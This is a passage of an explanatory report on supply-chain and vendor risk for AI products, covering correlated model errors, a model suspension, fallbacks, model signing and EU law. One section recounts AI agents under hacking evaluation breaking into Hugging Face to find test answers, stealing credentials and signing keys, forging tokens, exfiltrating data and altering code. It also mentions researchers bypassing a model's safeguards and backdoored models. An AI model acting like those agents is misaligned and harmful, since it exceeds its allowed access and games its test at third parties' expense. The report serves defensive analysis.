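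Other recent work also suggests that a vendor's name is a poor guide to which models make similar errors. In a small experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a large Qwen model from Alibaba were more similar to those of a Gemma model from Google than to those of a smaller Qwen model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Some of the models' training data may also have included the outcomes.

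*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different models that judged other models' answers. If the flaws of the five models in the example correlated that strongly, the standard deviation would rise from about 10 to about 14, and the five would spread risk about as well as two or three independent models.

The evidence closest to security comes from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software. It cites a finding that combining models made programs more reliable, but by less than half as much as expected if the models' errors were independent, and a study in which nine models from several vendors made broadly the same coding errors. A company that uses one vendor's model to check code written by another's should expect the checker to miss some of the same flaws. Kim and colleagues observed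 this when they used models as judges, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake.

All of these studies measure wrong answers. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which may explain the models' shared mistakes, but they run separate servers and sign separate contracts. A second vendor should therefore protect much better against losing access to a model than against wrong answers.

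### How an export order took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model, effective immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

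Companies that resold the model had to suspend it too. Vercel suspended Fable 5 on its AI gateway for all users and told them it didn't know "if or when" access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Anthropic also had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so customers couldn't have kept access by switching to one of those resellers.

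The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day, about 18 days after the suspension. Bove (2026) confirms the return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The restored service had a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

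The suspension probably did limited damage, because Fable 5 was three days old and few products can have depended on it. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so developers could go back to one of them. A similar order against a model that thousands of products had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

Switching vendors would have worked in June but might not work next time. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an interest in showing this, but if the finding is right, the government could have used the same reasoning to restrict several vendors at once.

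### How OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor ended

Cursor's users had more warning that they would lose access to OpenAI's models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the tool, proposing 12 November as the cutoff. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited a broken contract at Twitter and Elon Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but withheld future models, including Astra.

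Cursor already offered other companies' models and had released Grok 4.5 together with SpaceX's AI business in July. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Developers who wanted to keep OpenAI's models could have connected their own accounts. However, Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of Cursor's most convenient features relied on model access through Cursor.

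The law gave these developers little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave, but not those whose provider stops serving them. It is also unsettled whether the rules cover access to a hosted model.

In the end OpenAI didn't cut off access. On 12 November it extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial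 terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and suggestions that it wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing are guesses.

We don't know how well Cursor's users would have coped. Cursor was also unusually well placed because its owner is wealthy and makes its own models. A small vendor whose only supplier cancelled the contract would have had about eleven weeks to rebuild its product.

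### What a fallback model protects against

Vendors also lose models through ordinary retirements. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that, after six months' notice, requests to these models will return an error after that date and fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. Google instead sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps products running, but a vendor that missed the announcement may be selling a product whose refusals and weaknesses nobody has tested.

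A vendor can prepare for all these losses by setting up a fallback, a second model that the gateway tries if the main one returns an error or takes too long. This works for outages, suspensions and retirements that produce an error. It doesn't help when the main model responds normally but gives a wrong or harmful answer, because the gateway receives no error.

The second model also has to work with the vendor's product. Even models from the same company accept different settings. A program that runs GPT-5 with "minimal" reasoning, for example, must change that setting before it can use GPT-6.1 Terra. Instructions that make one model polite and cautious may work badly on another, so the vendor has to run all its tests on both.

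Fallback providers may also lack capacity. If a provider that handles 60% of all requests fails and all its customers switch, the remaining providers have to handle two and a half times their usual load. The more concentrated the market is, the less a vendor can rely on a fallback that worked under normal conditions.

### The security cost of a second supplier

A fallback gives another company access to customers' questions, and that company has its own suppliers, as OpenAI had Mixpanel. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance per year of a long outage and, separately, a 5% chance of leaking the data it receives. If a vendor sends data to two independent providers, the chance that both have a long outage in the same year falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least one leaks data rises to nearly 10%.

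The vendor must also protect a second key and check a second set of terms. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies may need controls on any system that automatically sends requests to a restricted model, because use by a foreign employee can count as an export. A gateway that picks whichever model is available could break such a rule without anyone deciding to.

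If the gateway treats a refusal as a failure, an attacker might be able to choose the weaker fallback model by sending a request that the main model refuses. A vendor should switch models only when the service is unavailable. Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, but this is easier to justify because it is meant to keep suspicious requests away from the more capable model.

Keeping the second supplier on standby avoids much of the extra exposure. The vendor signs the contract and regularly tests the connection with made-up questions, but sends no customer data until the main model fails. It can also set a low spending limit on the standby API key and raise it when needed. Alternatively, the vendor can run a downloaded model on its own server. This keeps the data away from a second provider, and no provider can withdraw the model, but the vendor has to secure the server and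 replace the hosted provider's filters.

For some tasks the best fallback uses no model. The retailer's customers mostly want to know where their parcel is, and an ordinary web page that looks up an order number can show them. The page can't answer every question, but it doesn't share the assistant's flaws, and it sends no data to another AI company.

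## The Hugging Face break-in, signed models and bills of materials

A vendor that keeps a downloaded model as a fallback probably got it from Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face reported that its public models were unharmed, but people who had downloaded models that week mostly had to trust that report. A cryptographic signature from a model's publisher would have let them check for themselves whether anyone had altered the files.

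### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one production server. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's VPN, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging.

The agents were looking for answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

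The agents could also make changes, which is the most worrying part for people who download models. On 13 July, they modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. The change never reached the main code or a release. The agents had also found access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone with such a token can replace the files in its owner's models, and the site will treat the change as an update by the owner.

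### How Hugging Face checked for tampering

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) makes a stronger claim about the company's own software than about its users' uploads. It describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean", but reports only that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and Spaces.

The difference probably reflects what Hugging Face could check. The Italian IT company noze explains in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) that the published images and packages matched their expected hashes. Hugging Face builds these itself, so it knows what they should contain. It has no such reference for the millions of models that other people upload and can change at any time. It can search its logs for suspicious activity, but a change made with a stolen token may look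 normal.

Hugging Face was more definite by 27 July, when it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It reported that, apart from the five datasets, the intrusion had affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. This is hard to reconcile with one detail in OpenAI's report, which says the agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset repository that they had "repurposed". The two accounts agree if the agents had created that repository themselves. Otherwise, they added files to someone else's public dataset, though they did not necessarily alter the data already there.

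The accounts of the code change also differ. noze writes that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, while OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that someone later deleted. Dubach's narrower wording in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that no unauthorised change shipped, fits both accounts. He also warns that this does not mean the agents never had write access.

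Outsiders have confirmed only parts of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike help check its understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face brought in its own forensic specialists. The best support for Hugging Face's account may be OpenAI's separate records of the agents' activity and both companies' reports that the code change never shipped.

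Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This was useful for people who publish models, because an attacker could use a stolen token to change their files. But it gave people who only download models no way to check whether a file was genuine.

### What a downloader could have verified

A company that had downloaded a model in June and recorded its hashes could have downloaded it again after the intrusion and compared the hashes. If they matched, the files had not changed, but if they differed, the company would still have had to check whether the publisher had released an update.

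Someone who downloaded the model for the first time on 14 July had no earlier copy to compare it with. Hugging Face shows hashes for large files on its website, but an intruder who controls the site could change the file and the hash together. The downloader needs a reference that the intruder can't change, such as a signature from the model's publisher.

### How a publisher signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for this in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature can cover a model's weights, its configuration files and its tokenizer, the part that splits text into units the model can process. The process works as follows:

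1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It writes the files' names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the program also records the signature in a public log to which entries can be added but not removed.
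5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

If an intruder changes a single number in a weights file, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. Updating the manifest to match would invalidate its signature, so to pass both checks the intruder would have to sign the new manifest as the publisher.

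The manifest and signature go in a small separate file that the publisher can store next to the model, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The model files themselves don't change, so the method works with pickle, safetensors and GGUF. It also protects chat templates and any Python files that come with the model, if the publisher includes them in the manifest.

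Verifying a signed model requires reading every file in full. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a company may not want to repeat the check each time a server starts. It can instead verify the model once after downloading it and keep it in storage that other programs can't write to.

A signature applies only to the exact files the publisher signed. If someone fine-tunes the model or converts it to GGUF, the hashes change and the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the new version can sign it, but that signature doesn't show which model they started from. Many people who run models at home download conversions made by volunteers, so a signature from the original laboratory would not directly help them.

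### Stored keys and keyless signing

A publisher can create a signing key and keep it for months or years. This suits a company that already manages its own keys and certificates, and users can verify the signature without contacting an outside service. But they first need an authentic copy of the publisher's public key or certificate. A copy posted beside the model is not reliable, because an intruder could replace it.

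Anyone who steals the private key can sign files as the publisher until users stop accepting that key. The July intrusion included such a theft, though the key was for logins, not models. noze reports that the agents found a signing key among the stored secrets of a Hugging Face cluster and used it to make valid identity tokens. With a token forged from Hugging Face's signing material, they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

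Keyless signing avoids storing a private key long term. Despite the name, the program does create a key, but it uses the key once and discards it. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the temporary key to that account for about ten minutes. The log entry shows that the signature was made during that time, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires. A release pipeline can sign the same way under its own identity.

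To verify a keyless signature, the user has to specify who should have signed the model. In the example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user enters the expected identity and the service that confirms it, such as Google or GitHub. Without this step, the check would show only that somebody had signed the files.

An attacker who takes over the publisher's account or pipeline can still sign a malicious model, but the signature then appears in the public log. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the OpenSSF's signing tool, notes that the log makes signing events discoverable. Somebody still has to watch the log to notice the malicious signature. A company that doesn't want a public record of its internal models can run a private copy of Sigstore.

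### What build provenance adds

A signature shows who approved a set of files but not how they were made. Build provenance is a signed record of what the builder produced, which build system it used, which instructions it followed and which source files went in. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google (2023) proposed extending to machine learning because signatures alone leave some questions about a model unanswered.

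SLSA has three main levels for builds. At level 1, a provenance record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of the build's reach, so a malicious build step can't easily forge the record.

A good record for a fine-tuned model would include hashes of the base model and the training examples, the exact version of the training program and the main settings. A buyer could use it to check whether the model came from the claimed base. Such a record is harder to produce than one for ordinary software because a laboratory may train a large model in several stages over months, on machines that don't work like a standard build service. Outsiders usually can't check the record by repeating the training, because it costs too much and small differences in hardware arithmetic can change the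 resulting weights.

Tools for model provenance have also lagged behind those for signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper *Signing ML artifacts* describes support for signed provenance in the OpenSSF's library as planned for future releases.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. For the retailer's chat assistant, it would include the gateway library and its version, the foundation model, any fine-tuned derivative and the data used for fine-tuning. If researchers found a flaw in one of these, the vendor could search its bills of materials and quickly see which products were affected.

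Two formats for bills of materials are common. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has covered machine learning since version 1.5.

| Question | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.5 and later |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of model is it? | Type of model, field of use, training settings | Task, architecture, training approach |
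| What data went into it? | Links to the training and test datasets | A list of datasets |
| How well does it work? | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Performance measures, with details of the data they apply to |
| What could go wrong? | Limitations and a safety risk assessment | Technical limitations, ethical and fairness considerations |
| What is known about the data? | Size, collection method, known bias, sensitive personal information | Contents, sensitivity and who is responsible for it |

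Most of these AI fields are optional, so a bill can follow the format correctly and contain almost no information about the model. In 2021, the US Commerce Department specified seven minimum items for ordinary software: the supplier, the component's name, its version, another unique identifier, its relationship to other components, the author of the bill and the time of writing. A model entry with all seven could still leave out the training data. In August 2025, CISA proposed an expanded list that includes a hash of each component, which would make it easier to match an entry with the file.

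The bill also needs a reliable link to the model it describes. On GitHub, the developer ralphbean explains that signatures, SLSA provenance and bills of materials can all use the same format for signed statements, and asks whether the model's signature should also include the hashes of the other documents. Replacing an unfavourable bill with a better one would then break the signature, but the publisher would also have to sign the model again after correcting a mistake in the bill.

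### Four attacks on a signed model

These tools offer very different protection depending on where the attacker intervenes.

| Attack | Does the signature check stop it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file on the hub | Yes, if the user requires the publisher's signature | A hash recorded before the change |
| Someone imitates a well-known publisher | Only if the user checks the signer's identity | A trusted list of publishers' identities |
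| Someone hijacks the publisher's pipeline | No | Provenance, if the attack leaves a trace in it |
| Someone poisons the training data | No | A detailed bill of materials, after someone finds the poison |

If the agents had replaced a signed model on Hugging Face, anyone who verified it against the publisher's identity would have received an error. Verification also works for copies stored elsewhere. During the July incident, an agent also exploited a flaw in OpenAI's own package store that let it store its container image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any job used the false image, but a program requesting the trusted image by name could have received it. Checking the image's signature or hash would have revealed the substitution.

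However, an attacker who can't forge a signature can still delete it, and a user may not notice the deletion if most models on the hub are unsigned. The protection therefore depends on the user knowing that the publisher always signs, and on a program that refuses to load the model without a signature.

In 2023, researchers at the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first moon landing and uploaded it as "EleuterAI", a misspelling of the real publisher, EleutherAI. Google argued that signatures would make this kind of attack detectable, because a tampered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to the attacker. But tracing the signature may reveal little, since it might lead only to a newly opened email account.

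An impostor can sign a model with their own account, and the signature will be valid. *Fake OpenAI privacy filter Hugging Face attack* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI model that attackers uploaded to Hugging Face in May 2026, which they could have signed this way. The verification program would have warned users who told it to expect a signature from OpenAI, but not users who copied the expected identity from the fake model's page. Users need to get the signer's identity from another source, such as the company's website or a list their employer maintains.

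When an attacker controls the official pipeline that signs releases, the malicious version gets a genuine signature, as LiteLLM's Docker users found in October 2026. Checking the signer's identity doesn't help, because the release was signed with the expected identity.

Provenance could have revealed that attack, in which the pipeline took its code from a lookalike repository. If the provenance record had included that repository, an automated check for the real repository's exact name would have rejected the release, but a person reading the record might well have missed the extra hyphen. Provenance would not help if an attacker added malicious code to the real repository, because the record would then accurately describe a normal build.

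A laboratory that unknowingly trains on poisoned documents will sign the resulting model, and the signature check will succeed because the files are the ones the laboratory meant to publish. A hash or signature would not distinguish a backdoored model, like those that Souly and colleagues trained, from a clean one.

Provenance can show that the laboratory trained on the dataset it had reviewed, but not that the reviewers found every problem. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, bills of materials could help vendors find the models trained on it and any models derived from them. An entry such as "publicly available web pages" would be too vague for this.

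### Who signs models and who checks

The best-known publishers of signed models are large companies. NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in 2025, and that October IBM released its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face with signature files. Many other models on Hugging Face come from individuals who have no release process and may not have heard of signing. Keyless signing removes much of the work, but they still have to decide to sign.

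Checking signatures is the weaker part of model signing. In 2023, Google wanted machine-learning libraries to verify signatures in their normal model-loading functions, and hubs to mark signed models with a badge. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues released a command-line program and a Python library, and wrote that integrations with other libraries were still planned. With these tools, a user has to install an extra package, find the publisher's identity and run a separate command before loading the model. Few people are likely to do that if the model already works without it. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no common pattern of checking a file's hash or publisher in the code they studied.

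Published information about models is also uneven. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model descriptions on Hugging Face and found that publishers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation results and environmental impact least often. The study is two years old and covered ordinary descriptions rather than bills of materials, but it bears on the quality of today's bills because some tools generate them from the same pages. OWASP's AIBOM Generator, for example, creates a CycloneDX bill from a model's Hugging Face page and scores it for completeness. A publisher can get a high score by filling in many fields, even if no one has checked the answers.

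Hosted models are even harder to verify, because the customer never receives the files. A provider could give customers a bill of materials, but they could not compare it with the weights on the provider's servers. An accurate bill might still show, for example, whether the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues found making nearly identical mistakes have a common origin.

Making verification the default would raise the same problem as PyTorch's change to `weights_only`, but on a larger scale. If a loading library refused every unsigned model, most models would stop working, and users would look for a way to turn the check off. If it only displayed a warning, users would see it almost every time and soon ignore it. A library could instead start with publishers that have committed to signing everything, and refuse any model under their names if the signature is missing or wrong.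 Models from everyone else would load as before. Companies can already apply this rule by downloading models through an internal store that checks each one before developers can use it.

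## Laws and codes that make vendors answer for defaults

Signing a model is voluntary, and so were the safer defaults that PyTorch, the MCP kits and Ray eventually adopted. No general EU law on product security required those defaults. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) changes this for companies that sell software or connected hardware in the EU. From 11 December 2027, new products must have a secure default configuration. Manufacturers have also had to report certain attacks on their products since 11 September 2026.

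The EU's legal database marks the Cyber Resilience Act as changed since its publication, but NCSC Ireland's page *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, updated on 11 September 2026, still gives the same start dates. The AI Act adds some duties for companies that make AI models. Britain and the United States rely mostly on voluntary codes and pledges.

### What counts as a secure default

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to assess the risks to its product and then apply a list of requirements wherever they are relevant, but it doesn't prescribe particular settings. The product must control access (for example, by authentication), offer attackers few ways in, and record relevant internal activity unless the user opts out. Users must be able to reset it to its original state. A manufacturer that decides a requirement doesn't apply must justify this in the product's technical documentation.

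A company could use this flexibility to repeat Anyscale's argument that keeping strangers out is the operator's job. But the risk assessment must also cover "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes what people are likely to do whatever the instructions say. Since internet scans keep finding thousands of open Ollama servers, the maker of a similar program could hardly claim that nobody would put it online by mistake.

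The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers can't use their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs to decide which risks are acceptable. The guidance isn't binding, though, and a court may have to decide whether a warning in the documentation can ever replace a login.

Manufacturers also lack an official checklist. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has recognised for this purpose. The EU had recognised none for this Act by 27 July 2026, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu.

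The Act also lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree on a less secure default for a tailor-made product. A bank that orders its own version of an assistant could accept weaker settings, and its customers would have no say.

### Updates, and products already on sale

The Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Security updates must be free and, where applicable, install automatically unless the user opts out or postpones them. A manufacturer may limit repairs to the newest version of a program if users of older versions can move to it without paying for the program or for changes to their own systems.

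These rules bear on LiteLLM's plan to give paying customers the most urgent fixes first. The Act lets a manufacturer withhold the details of a flaw until users have had a chance to install the fix, but the manufacturer must release the fix without delay. However, Orrick explains that a company offering both a paid and a free open-source version has only the lighter duties of an open-source steward for the free one. The Act might therefore guarantee prompt fixes mainly to paying customers, who would get them first anyway.

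Products that go on sale before 11 December 2027 have to meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. For downloaded software, small updates don't change the original sale date. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a program that first goes on sale on 1 January 2028. A customer who buys a slightly updated version four weeks later still gets a product with the original date. By the same reasoning, a program released before the deadline could receive bug fixes for years and keep an unsafe default. Few AI products will go that long without larger changes, though, and a new feature that adds a security risk the manufacturer hadn't foreseen can make the program count as new.

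### Checking other people's components

A manufacturer must make sure that outside components, including free ones, don't compromise its product's security. The Act suggests several checks. The manufacturer can look for a CE mark, with which a component's maker declares that the component meets EU rules. It can also check whether the component gets regular security updates and whether public databases list any flaws in it, or run its own tests.

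These checks would catch an abandoned library or an old version of Ollama. They would have done little against the malicious LiteLLM releases, which came from a project with frequent security updates and were too new to appear in a vulnerability database. Pinning versions, waiting before upgrading and checking signatures address more of these risks, but the suggested checks include none of them.

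The manufacturer must also draw up a bill of materials that lists at least the top-level dependencies, the components the developer added directly. Many companies received LiteLLM inside another package, so a list that meets the minimum could leave it out. The authorities can ask for the list, but the manufacturer doesn't have to give it to customers.

If a manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it has to fix the flaw in its own product, tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer doesn't have to tell the maintainer if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows. This should spare volunteer maintainers from hundreds of messages about the same flaw.

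### The reporting duties since September 2026

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies used to disclose vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary information sharing. Manufacturers now have to use a shared website to report two kinds of event to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe incident |
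|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notice | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround | Within a month of the fuller notice |

An incident is severe if, for example, it could cause malicious code to run in the product or on a user's systems. Malicious releases like LiteLLM's fit this description, so a company that sells an affected product in the EU now has to send an early warning within a day. This duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act applied.

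Addleshaw Goddard explains that companies that build on a flawed component must report the flaw only if attackers have exploited it in the company's own product. The duty continues after the company stops supporting the product.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the event and what they can do. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but the national team can inform users if the manufacturer is too slow.

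The deadlines may be hard to enforce. They run from when a manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which the Commission takes to mean when the manufacturer is reasonably certain of it after an initial assessment. But when the reporting website opened, it had no field for recording that time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. A company accused of reporting late would have to prove the time from its own records.

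Official pages aren't entirely clear about who already has to report. NCSC Ireland writes that "all entities" must report. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the duties of manufacturers and open-source stewards together, while ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says that stewards will use the website "once applicable". The text of the Act supports a later date for stewards, because it brings forward only the article on manufacturers' reports. The separate article that extends reporting to stewards applies from December 2027.

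### Hosted services, hubs and open-source projects

The Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard, this includes a phone app but normally not a web application that people use only through a browser. The manufacturer's own servers count as part of an installed product if the product needs them for one of its functions. A model hosted by another company doesn't count, because the manufacturer didn't design it or have it designed.

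Salesloft's Drift, which visitors used in a browser, would therefore probably fall outside the Act. Microsoft 365 Copilot is harder to classify because people also use it inside installed Office programs. If those programs bring Copilot's servers within the Act, Microsoft will have to publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes there, including ones it rates below critical. That requirement could cover a fault like the one in Copilot's audit log.

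The EU's NIS2 directive applies to cloud providers that are medium-sized or larger. It requires them to manage risks to their own networks and systems, but doesn't include the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on products' default settings.

Model hubs and package registries also have few duties. Under the Act, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market, so Hugging Face and PyPI don't have to check each upload as a seller would.

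Free open-source software is outside the main rules if its maker doesn't earn money from it. A maker can earn money from free software indirectly, for instance by using it to sell other services. Ollama's program is free, but it also gives users access to the company's paid cloud, so regulators could decide that the program is a commercial product.

The Act creates a role with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations, including some foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, eventually, report some incidents. They can't be fined under the Act. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, seems to fit this role. As a steward, it would have no legal duty to ship the MCP kits with protection against DNS rebinding turned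 on. A company that sells a product built with the kits would have to make it secure by default.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, its term for foundation models. Under Article 25, a company that provides a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must have written agreements with its component suppliers about the information, technical access and other help they will give. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

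The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. If a high-risk product is covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity rules by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, provided its declaration shows that the product reaches the required level.

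Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation covers topics such as what the model can do, how to integrate it and what kinds of data went into it, but includes little about security. Makers are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and details of its design, unless it is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

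Article 55 also requires makers of models with systemic risk to test them against attacks, report serious incidents and adequately protect both the model and the equipment it runs on. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, impose fines and demand documents, including records of security practices. A small vendor that builds on the model gets no similar right to inspect its maker's security.

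### An assistant built from open parts

Suppose that in 2028 a firm in Lyon starts selling an assistant that answers questions about orders. Shops install it on their own servers. The firm made it by lightly fine-tuning an open-weight model from Hugging Face and adding the free version of an open-source gateway, whose developer also sells a paid version.

| Who | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | Duties under the AI Act |
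|---|---|---|
| The firm in Lyon | Secure defaults, updates, component checks and reports for the whole assistant | Make sure customers know they are talking to an AI |
| The gateway's developer | A steward's duties for the free version, a manufacturer's for the paid one | None for the gateway |
| The model's publisher | Probably none if it earns nothing from the model | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data; more if the exemption doesn't apply |
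| The model hub | None for hosting alone | None for hosting alone |

The firm in Lyon owes the shops a secure product, including the gateway inside it. If the gateway comes with its access check switched off, the firm has to switch the check on or protect the gateway another way. The gateway's developer may have owed the firm nothing beyond a steward's policy. Orrick explains that a manufacturer isn't responsible for whether each open-source component complies with the Act by itself, but its own product must comply fully. This is an improvement for the shops, because they can hold one company to account without knowing what a gateway is.

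The Act helps much less if the model has a backdoor. The publisher and the hub may have no duty to look for one. The firm in Lyon has to exercise due diligence, but no test can rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so it could comply fully with the law and still sell a compromised product. It is also unclear whether weights count as software, because the Act defines software as computer code. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish guidance on how the two Acts fit together.

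Another gap could open if the firm ran the same assistant on its own servers and let shops use it through a browser, because the product rules would normally no longer apply. NIS2 might apply instead, but usually not if the firm had only 30 employees and modest sales. The shops would then have to rely mainly on their contract and on data-protection law. If a shop's technician downloaded the free gateway and set it up without the firm, there might be no manufacturer responsible for its default settings.

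### Voluntary codes and government purchasing

In November 2023, British and US cyber security agencies published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from many other countries. The guidelines recommend making the most secure setting the only option where possible. If users need a choice, the default should resist common attacks. This advice is clearer than the wording of the Cyber Resilience Act, but it is voluntary.

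Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is also voluntary. It asks companies to justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented or poorly secured component, and to retest outside models before using them. The standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Requiring that standard in a contract takes a buyer less work than writing its own list of demands.

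In the US, CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies, and the list later grew to more than 250. Signatories promised to try to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as getting more customers to use multi-factor login and reducing default passwords. The pledge carries no penalties, so it depends on somebody pressing the companies to keep it, and the two officials who led CISA's campaign left in April 2025.

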